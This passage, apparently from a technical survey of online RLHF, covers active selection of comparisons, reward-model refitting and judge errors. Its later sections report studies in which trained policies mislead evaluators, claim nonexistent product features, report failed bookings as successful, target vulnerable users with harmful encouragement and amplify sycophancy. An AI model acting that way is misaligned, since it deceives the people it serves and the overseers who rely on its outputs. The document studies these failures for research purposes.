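Instead of sending random pairs to the judge, developers can generate many candidates and try to pick the most informative ones. This is known as *active selection*. Christiano and colleagues did it with an ensemble of reward models:

1. Train three reward models, each on a different random resample of the existing labels.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the judge will see.
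3. Use each reward model to predict the judge's choice for every pair.
4. Send the judge the pairs for which the three predictions vary most.

Suppose all three models give a 50% chance that the judge prefers the first clip in one pair, while for another pair they give 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is 50% for both pairs. The models agree that the judge could go either way on the first pair, so another label would probably teach them little. On the second pair their predictions differ, and a label would show which model is closer to the truth.

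Christiano and colleagues found that this rule performed worse than random choice on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, count these 2017 results as an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and say that an ideal rule would estimate how valuable each answer would be.

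Gleave and Irving then tried the same idea on language models and found no significant benefit. They had about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries but used only 4,096 labels for each selection rule, which was applied to 16 random comparisons at each step. Over five runs, reward models trained on the pairs with the most disagreement were not significantly more accurate than those trained on random pairs.

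To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This let them measure each ensemble's error exactly and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at best 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. They suspect that the members were too similar because all started from the same pre-trained language model. If every member makes the same error in scoring a response, they will not disagree about it, and the rule will not select it.

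Choosing the pairs that a reward model rated closest to 50–50 didn't help either. Gleave and Irving think this rule mostly found pairs on which people's choices were close to random. The rule accounts for the $p(1-p)$ term in the information formula but not for how much the responses differ.

Their test may understate the benefit of active selection, because the rules could choose only from existing pairs. Asghari and colleagues' exploration rule could pair newly written responses, and it did better than random choice. The fixed random networks in its ensemble may also have prevented the false agreement that Gleave and Irving suspected.

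### Informative about the wrong behaviour

A comparison can improve the reward model without helping the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. They used PEBBLE, a popular method that stores the agent's past behaviour and picks clips from it for the judge to compare. Whether chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement, the clips often came from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. Labels on these clips could make the reward model more accurate across the square as a whole, but they gave the agent little guidance in the areas it was visiting.

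These labels count as online because the judge provides them during training, but many concern an older policy. This problem doesn't arise when every clip comes from the current policy, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose choosing clips at random from the agent's most recent behaviour. On most tasks, they allowed queries only about the latest 10 trajectories, compared with 100 in PEBBLE. They also drew half the data for training the policy from recent behaviour and cut each labelled clip into many shorter ones to enlarge the reward model's training set. The combined method, QPA, used a single reward model, whereas PEBBLE used an ensemble of three and chose pairs by the disagreement among them.

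In the simulated tasks below, a program labelled the clips according to the true reward. Scores are averages over five runs, and the last column is for an agent trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
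| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |

On walking and four-legged running, the gains were largest with the fewest labels. The standard deviation between runs was often above 100, so the smaller differences are uncertain. At least part of the gain came from the change in queries, because PEBBLE improved considerably on three tasks when Hu and colleagues changed only the queries. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the agent's full history.

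They explain the result with a bound on the error in the agent's estimates of future reward. If the reward model is wrong by $\epsilon$ on average in the situations that the current policy encounters, this error is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, plus any error from the estimation itself. The reward model's mistakes in other situations don't affect the bound. But the bound applies only to the current policy, and training may soon take the agent into those situations. QPA therefore relies on a steady supply of new labels. On some of the harder tasks, its progress stalled after the labels stopped.

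Restricting queries to recent behaviour could also make the pairs too similar. This is probably less of a problem for robots than for language models. A walking robot passes through many positions, so two clips of the same policy can look very different, whereas two responses to one prompt are often much more similar.

### Does active selection help language models?

Recent tests disagree, partly because they measure different things. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods using fixed collections of responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A gold reward model supplied the labels. They trained a small reward model in rounds and measured how well it ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

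The best results came from two versions of *D-optimality*, a classical rule that considers a whole batch of comparisons at once. It adds up the information from every pair in a matrix and chooses the batch with the largest determinant. Suppose there are two features, and each comparison provides 0.42 units of information about one of them. Two comparisons that both concern the first feature give

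$$\det\begin{pmatrix}0.84 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = 0,$$

while one comparison for each feature gives

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}0.42 & 0\\ 0 & 0.42\end{pmatrix} \approx 0.18.$$

D-optimality therefore avoids repeated questions and pairs that are too similar or too lopsided. Shen and colleagues apply the rule to the last layer of a neural reward model, which is usually a weighted sum of features the network has learned, even though the model as a whole isn't a weighted sum of given features. The rule worked better with smaller batches and more frequent refitting. For every selection method, comparing responses to different prompts also made labels more useful in most cases.

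*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that classical rules such as D-optimality are poorly suited to preferences. It proposes two new selection algorithms, which needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

Shen and colleagues never trained a policy, so their results don't show whether a better reward model would have produced better responses. Their pool of responses stayed as varied throughout, which makes informative pairs easier to find than after training has narrowed a policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues trained a policy on its own changing outputs, and active selection still helped.

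Oh and colleagues also trained policies online but found little benefit from their rule for selecting comparisons. The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. The team compared this rule with random choice on three small language models and four judges, with three runs each. In the harmlessness tests, the rule and random choice each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and judge.

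These combinations have the biggest contrasts. The benchmark columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
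| Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |

With GPT-5-mini, the most capable judge in these tests, random choice had a higher win rate than active selection for all three policies. With the weaker judges, active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in the policy's general abilities. Oh and colleagues describe this benefit as clearest for Gemma-2B, but Llama-3.2-3B shows nearly the same pattern with the DeBERTa judge. The large averages come from a few runs that went badly wrong, and three runs per method are too few to show how often random choice leads to a collapse. The same judge also supplied the labels and determined the win rates, so a high win rate may reflect only how well the policy exploited that judge.

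The negative result applies most directly to this selection rule. A large difference in implicit reward means the policy already strongly favours one response, so the judge's answer is often predictable. Oh and colleagues did not test D-optimality or ensemble disagreement, which would choose different pairs. They also had no separate reward model to refit, and their largest policy had 7 billion parameters.

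Active selection also took about 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is hard to justify if an AI judge can label more pairs cheaply, but human labels cost much more. Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work.

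## What goes wrong when the reward model is refitted while the policy trains?

Accurate, informative labels can improve the reward model without improving the policy. Refitting changes the reward during training, when the agent's stored experience and estimates of future reward are still based on the old version. It can also erase distinctions the reward model learned from earlier labels.

### Stored rewards go out of date

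Many robot-control algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they reuse many times. Each entry records a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. When the reward is learned, the recorded reward is the score the reward model gave at the time. After a few refits, the buffer holds scores from several versions of the reward model, and the agent learns from all of them.

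The agent also estimates the total future reward that each action will bring. For an action $a$ in state $s$, a typical algorithm moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the stored reward, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A refit can make both terms wrong.

Suppose an agent has found a loop that earns 1 point per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The judge dislikes the loop, and the next version of the reward model scores it 0. If half the stored entries for the loop still contain the old reward, the average target is $0.5 + 0.99Q$, and the estimate settles at 50 instead of 0. The agent will keep choosing the loop over anything it values at less than 50.

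Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, remedy this problem by recalculating the reward of every entry in the buffer after every refit. This step, which they call *relabelling*, needs no new answers from the judge because the current reward model supplies the scores.

Relabelling corrects $r$ immediately, but $V(s')$ takes longer, so for a while the agent pursues a reward that the refitted model no longer assigns. In the loop, the first target after relabelling is $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$. Each full update lowers the estimate by 1%, so it takes about 69 updates to halve it.

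Christiano and colleagues had reduced the problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn from recent experience and then discard it. Lee and colleagues object that these algorithms need far more experience and so also make poor use of the judge's labels. In their test on a four-legged walking task, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per condition, relabelling significantly improved performance. On three walking and running tasks, the complete PEBBLE method matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An on-policy version of the older method did worse than its on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward, even with at least as many labels as PEBBLE. PEBBLE also made other changes, such as adding a period of exploration before the first query, so the four-legged walking test is better evidence for relabelling.

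Hu and colleagues address these slow value estimates with extra training on recent behaviour, so the estimates improve fastest in the situations that the judge has just labelled. The extra training helped slightly on some tasks when used alone, and worked much better when combined with queries about recent behaviour. Once the labels stopped, Hu and colleagues returned to sampling the whole buffer evenly.

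### The scale of the scores can drift

A refit can change the scale of the reward model's scores without changing how it ranks responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores depends on how consistently the judge prefers one response to the other. If the better response wins every labelled comparison, scaling up the scores always lowers the loss, so the scale depends on how long the developers train the reward model. A new batch of labels or a longer refit can therefore produce larger scores.

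This matters because the KL-penalised optimum depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrated behaviour C, the policy trained with $\beta = 0.5$ had a true reward of 0.42. If a refit doubled every score and the developers kept $\beta$ at 0.5, they would get the policy previously obtained with $\beta = 0.25$, which had a true reward of −1.72.

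The usual remedy is normalisation, which rescales the scores to a fixed mean and spread. McKinney and colleagues, who did this with a running average, explain that it gives the value estimates a steadier target and lets one set of learning rates work throughout training. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number and adds a constant.

Shifting or rescaling the reward can change what the policy learns. If an agent can end an episode early, subtracting a constant from every step's reward can make stopping more attractive than continuing. With a KL penalty, rescaling changes the trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. Suppose the developers normalise on the current policy's responses, and the spread of scores shrinks from 1 to 0.2 as the responses become more alike. Dividing by 0.2 instead of 1 makes every difference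 in reward five times as large, which is equivalent to cutting the KL coefficient $\beta$ to a fifth. Normalising each version of the reward model on the same fixed set of responses avoids this.

### Forgetting earlier comparisons

The A/B/C example also shows how a refit can lose information. The policy trained with $\beta = 0.25$ mostly chose C, so 1,000 random pairs from it include, on average, only 0.7 comparisons between A and B, compared with 419 for the starting policy. About half of all such batches contain none.

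Suppose the developers refit the reward model from scratch on one of those batches. They learn that C is bad, since it loses nearly all of its 164 comparisons with B. But they can rank A against B only by comparing each with C, and the batch has only about seven comparisons between A and C. There is a 41% chance that A wins all seven. If it does, nothing in the batch limits how high A's score can go, whereas B has lost a few comparisons with C, so the best fit puts A above B. The next policy would then switch from C to A, which has a true reward of 0, instead of to B, which has a true reward of 1.

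Pooling the old and new labels prevents this, because the reward model then learns how to rank A and B from the old labels and how to rank C from the new ones.

Developers who pool labels often restart the reward model from its base model at each refit, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Continuing from the previous version would give the old labels extra weight. With five passes over the pooled data per round, by the end of the fourth round the model would have trained on the first round's labels 20 times and on the newest labels only five times. It could memorise the old comparisons before it learned much from the new ones.

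Pooling becomes more expensive each round. If every round adds one batch and the developers refit on everything, ten rounds process 55 batches of labels in total, compared with 10 if they use each batch once. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, propose a method that uses each label once and then discards it. In place of the old labels, it keeps a matrix $H$ that records how strongly they constrained the reward model's weights $\theta$. A new label whose loss has gradient $g$ changes the weights to

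$$\theta - \eta H^{-1} g,$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The weights move little in directions that old labels had already settled, and further in directions about which those labels gave little information.

Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on 6,400 actively selected labels:

| Base of the reward model | Training | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
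| Llama-3-8B | One-pass | 70.4% | 1,489 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One-pass | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was more than three times as fast and about equally accurate. But the labels came from an existing dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the method retains information from comparisons collected under an earlier policy. The guarantees also apply only when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For large models, the researchers replace the full matrix with an approximation based on the current loss and a damping term that can grow during training. Damping slows changes in every direction, so it probably protects old information less selectively than the full matrix would.

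### How much history is enough?

A small simulation suggests that recent data can be inadequate even when it is perfectly accurate. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) trained a policy to choose a point in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward had a single peak at a target. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and then supplied five new points. The reward model, a small neural network, learned from the true rewards of the latest 50 points. The policy approached the target at first, then drifted away.

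Increasing the buffer to 500 points, which covers the last 100 rounds, didn't reliably prevent this failure. Keeping all the points, 20,000 by the end, let the policy get close to the target. Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each also largely solved the problem, even with a buffer of only the latest 50 points. Each result is an average over five runs.

Gauthier and colleagues explain that refitting corrects the scores of outputs the policy has been exploiting, but by then the policy may have moved into another poorly covered region. A small network probably makes this worse because it can't correct its scores in one region without disturbing them elsewhere.

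One proposed fix changes the policy's objective so that it discounts responses the reward model scores too high and favours those it scores too low. Developers don't know the true rewards, so a practical version estimates these errors from the last refit. If the refit lowered a response's score relative to an alternative, the score was probably too high and may still be.

In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, the practical version won 242 comparisons with standard iterated RLHF, lost 201 and tied 374. The researchers trained each policy only once, so this result could easily reflect differences between runs. A version that used the judge's preferences for every candidate response won 63% of its untied comparisons, but it had much more information from the judge. The test also limited responses to 32 tokens and refitted only the reward model's final layer.

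### When the policy can't recover

A better reward model may also arrive too late. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of batched elicitation. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, Pythia, which they had first fine-tuned on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. Each round had three steps:

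1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, from the same base model as before.
3. They trained a policy against the result for 6,000 steps and measured its gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions.

They varied which labels they used, how they combined the reward models from different rounds, and where the policy started each round. Most settings had eight runs.

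| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Newest 1,000 only | Much better than after one round |
| Labels | 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds | Slightly better than newest only |
| Labels | All labels so far | Best |
| Reward model | Newest only | Much better than after one round |
| Reward model | Average of the weights of all versions | Similar to newest only |
| Reward model | Mean score of all versions | Close to pooling labels, with larger reward models |
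| Reward model | Lowest score from any version | Close to pooling labels, with larger reward models |
| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned model | Most reliable |
| Starting policy | Partway to the latest policy | Steady improvement, but remained behind |
| Starting policy | Latest policy | Failed to recover |

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarting from the original model each round, gold scores stayed positive at that divergence whichever labels the researchers used. The learned and gold reward models' scores also moved closer together.

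Training the reward model on only the newest labels keeps the number at 1,000 each round, so the improvement between the first and fourth rounds must come mainly from labelling the outputs of a trained policy. Drawing 1,000 labels from all the rounds made them more varied but helped only slightly. Pooling all the labels helped more, but by the fourth round it used 4,000. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from having more labels. There is little sign that using only the newest labels made the reward model forget anything important.

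The choice of starting policy had a larger effect. In runs that continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised in the second round and didn't recover. Its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same label sampling method, policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviour that the policy produces, so a correct reward helps little if good responses have almost disappeared.

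In the A/B/C example, suppose the developers train the policy with $\beta = 0.25$, then train the resulting policy for a second round while the reward model still overrates C. The KL penalty now measures distance from a policy that already favours C. At the new optimum, B's probability falls to about 1 in 30,000.

Now suppose a refit corrects all the scores and the developers continue for a third round. The ideal policy under the penalised reward would choose B about 85% of the time. But if the current policy generates 256 responses per batch, it will produce B only about once in 116 batches, so it is unlikely to find that optimum. Restarting from the original policy, which chooses B 30% of the time, avoids this problem.

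The interpolation method tries to keep some of the previous round's progress. It starts the next policy from a weighted average of two sets of parameters, those with which the previous round began and those with which it ended:

$$\text{new start} = (1-\eta) \times \text{previous start} + \eta \times \text{previous result}.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ continues from the latest policy. Smaller values undo part of the last round's training, including some of the damage. The average gold score rose steadily with this method, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The method also did better with larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might eventually match restarting with more rounds.

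Restarting has a cost of its own, since each round throws away the previous policy and must relearn whatever was good about it.

### Why the gains levelled off

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever options the researchers chose. They also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores on the same scale. In every round, the mismatch first shrank as the policy approached the most recently labelled outputs, then grew again as the policy moved beyond them. Each refit moved the region that the labels covered well, but the policy could still leave it.

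Ideally, the process would reach a *performatively stable* reward model. If developers trained a policy against it and then refitted it to labels on that policy's outputs, they would get the same reward model back. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point if the loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model produce only small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition. In the A/B/C example with $\beta = 0.25$, raising C's learned score from 2 to 3 raises its probability from 15% to 91%. The process may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

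The experiment has important limits. The policy and reward models were tiny by current standards, the instructions came from one dataset, and the same gold model supplied the labels and the final scores. The KL penalty was also very weak. At $\beta = 0.0001$, a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. A stronger penalty might have prevented the worst failures in every condition. The researchers also did not train an offline policy on 4,000 labels from the original model, so the results don't show how much better the pooled online labels were than an equal number of offline ones.

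The size of the first batch may also have mattered. If these reward models, like those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, the first one was bound to be poor, and the pooled comparisons would have passed that threshold in the second round. This could explain part of the early improvement and part of the later plateau.

### Rewards that work for only one policy

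A policy can also perform well throughout online training but produce a reward model that can't train another policy. McKinney and colleagues' retraining test can detect this by training new agents on the frozen final reward. They took the idea from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), and note that new agents sometimes failed in that paper too.

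In the HalfCheetah experiments, longer training between rounds of labelling made new agents worse. The judge was not the cause, because a program drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model using the true reward. The researchers had also normalised the learned reward and relabelled the replay buffer as in PEBBLE. Those techniques help an agent adapt to a changing reward, but they don't make the final reward correct in situations the agent no longer encounters.

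Pooling the labels wasn't enough either. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, or 40 per round. The agent took 20,000 training steps between rounds in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. In the longest runs, it ran well after only a few rounds, so even the pooled labels included few examples of bad running.

The final reward model can have a flaw that the original agent wouldn't reveal. Suppose the model correctly prefers a speed of 10 to a speed of 9, but scores standing still the same as a speed of 9 because few labels involve standing still. An agent already running at 9 gets more reward by speeding up. A new agent begins near 0, and its first clumsy steps may lower its reward, so it learns to stand still.

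The original agent learned from a series of reward functions. Each only had to favour an improvement on what the agent was doing at the time, so none had to be right everywhere. Good performance during joint training is evidence about that series, and about the final reward function only in the states the agent visits at the end. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this weakness uses rewards to learn a policy, and that it is inaccurate to say it has learned a reward function.

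In their two-room grid, the researchers could see where the learned reward went wrong. The original agents spent most of their time in the inner room, where they earned the true reward, so the judge saw few clips from the outer room. The reward models sometimes gave spuriously high scores to places in the outer room, which could attract a new agent. The researchers calculated each new policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so its failures had to come from the reward rather than from bad luck in exploration.

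This also explains why averaging five reward models helped the new agents. If the models' errors in the outer room were independent, averaging would cut their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so a spurious peak in one model would be less likely to push the average above the correct reward for staying inside.

In the simpler grid, longer training between queries didn't harm new agents, but it eventually made the learned reward less similar to the true one, according to a standard measure of the distance between reward functions. McKinney and colleagues suggest that an agent in a world of only 10 by 10 cells either finds the best route or fails completely, which leaves little room for the gradual decline they saw in HalfCheetah. Both kinds of experiment used simple true rewards, so they don't show how common these failures are in large language models.

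If developers need only the finished policy, they can discard the reward model and ignore its errors on behaviour that policy no longer shows. Those errors matter if they want to use the reward model to train a larger policy, or to start again after a collapse. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable option was to restart from the original model every round. Each new reward model then had to guide a policy through behaviour that the latest policy no longer showed. This worked fairly well even when the reward model was fitted to only the newest labels, possibly because the policies restarted from a fine-tuned language model that could already write passable answers, whereas the new HalfCheetah agents had to begin with random movements.

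## What if the source of the preferences is wrong or can be influenced?

In many of the experiments so far, a program or a gold reward model supplied the labels, so the judge was right by definition. Real judges sometimes prefer the worse output. Fresh labels help the reward model predict the judge's preferences more accurately, but they can't correct those preferences when the judge is wrong about quality.

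### More labels, more certainty

Suppose a user asks a question based on a mistaken belief, and the policy can respond in two ways. Response A corrects the mistake and has a true reward of 1. Response B agrees with the user and has a true reward of 0. The judge finds B more pleasant and picks it 70% of the time.

| Number of labels | Chance that most of them favour A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
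| 11 | 8% |
| 101 | About 0.001% |

With a handful of labels, the reward model may rank A first by luck, but with many it almost certainly ranks B first, by a margin of about $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. More labels average out random labelling mistakes but not a consistent bias.

If the policy starts out equally likely to give either response, training with $\beta = 0.25$ makes it choose B about 97% of the time, more often than the judge does, and true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.03. Having the judge label the new policy's outputs doesn't help, because it still picks B in 70% of comparisons. In the earlier example, one new batch exposed the error in C's score only because the judge correctly rated C as bad.

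Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this kind of bias in general. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model that fits them perfectly, which leaves the judge's bias as the only source of error. If the starting policy agrees with probability $p$, training changes that probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

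where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses, $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones and $Z$ is the average over all responses. In the example, $m_1$ is 29.6, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 15.3, which gives an increase of 47 percentage points. A policy that almost never agrees at the start usually changes little, although a large enough reward gap can still make a rare response common.

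Training on the preferences of a judge who favours agreement in most comparisons doesn't always make agreement more common. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent one 99% of the time. The agreeing response wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the corrections have a slightly higher average reward, so a small amount of training makes agreement rarer.

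Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is by testing public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The reward models stayed frozen, so the experiment tested optimisation against existing preferences without online elicitation.

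### Labellers who reward copying

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues encountered a judge error while using human labellers and truly online elicitation. Their summarisation policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

Copying does have the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 on each dataset for the original language model. They had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying.

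The labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' study preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, by 97% to 3% for Reddit posts and 89% to 11% for news. It seems unlikely that the opening of a Reddit post is nearly always a better summary than one a person wrote. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Labellers could work faster by relying on checks for copied text.

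They say they missed this partly because collecting labels online made quality control harder. The labelling company had to assess its workers while the policy was training. By the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels. Labellers with the same habit could also have rewarded copying in an offline dataset, but the researchers would have had time to inspect the labels before using them to train a policy.

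### Wrong answers that look right

A policy can also raise its score by making mistakes harder for the judge to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people on two tasks. In one, the policy answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the policy wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

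Wen and colleagues used offline elicitation. For the questions, they used reward models fitted to existing human judgments, either on the same kind of task or from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
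|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the policy's outputs after training as before, so they hadn't become careless.

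Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The policy saw an extract so short that about 86–88% of questions could not be answered from it. Under those conditions, a policy has little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it can learn to sound correct.

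Chandna and colleagues restored the full passage for both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing passage was deliberate, because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

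The original experiment is therefore good evidence about judges who lack the information they need, but weak evidence about RLHF with well-informed judges. Giving judges the passage made a large difference, while collecting more labels from judges who hadn't read it wouldn't have raised accuracy.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from a simulated customer, played by a larger language model. The simulated customer chose a product and compared pairs of conversations. When it made these comparisons right after the conversations, its satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of its purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

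When the researchers then showed the judge a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for its preference, true value rose along with satisfaction. They call one of their training methods online because the policy generates new responses, but in both conditions they collected the preferences before training. The improvement came from the information the simulated outcome gave the judge, not from the timing of its answers.

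*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less truthful the assistants became when trained on immediate feedback. The share of responses claiming that a product had a feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown whether the product had it, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it. The policy's internal probabilities suggested that it had stopped reporting the facts faithfully, rather than become confused about them.

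### Learning from users

Chatbot users can also supply labels, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that labels from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophancy than labels from someone else, since the writer is more likely to share any mistaken belief the prompt expresses.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates this kind of training with truly online elicitation. In each round, simulated users talked to the current policy and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing conversations. The researchers then trained the policy directly on these ratings, without a separate reward model.

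The policy started out as a language model with safety training, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one task, it tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Every label was a fresh reaction to the current policy, but the users didn't know that the booking had failed.

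In a simulated therapy task, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A policy is less able to target ordinary labellers this way, because it usually knows nothing about them and can only learn tricks that work on labellers in general. The simulation had no offline comparison, so it shows that online elicitation can reinforce such behaviour, but not that offline elicitation would have been safer.

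In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post doesn't describe refitting a reward model during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that online elicitation failed.

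But OpenAI did collect fresh feedback on the new policy before release. It gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response. The new feedback came from the same kind of people whose ratings had encouraged the behaviour, and it did not expose the problem.

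### When an agent can choose what it learns

In the cases above, the judge is wrong or badly informed. A different problem arises when an agent benefits from changing what its reward model will learn later. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it over the same lifetime.

Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let the learning process assign a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each possible reward function $R$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the history merely provides evidence about those facts:

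$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Otherwise it is *influenceable*.

The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the agent's expectation of the reward function it will eventually learn is the same whatever policy it follows, and *riggable* if some policy can shift that expectation.

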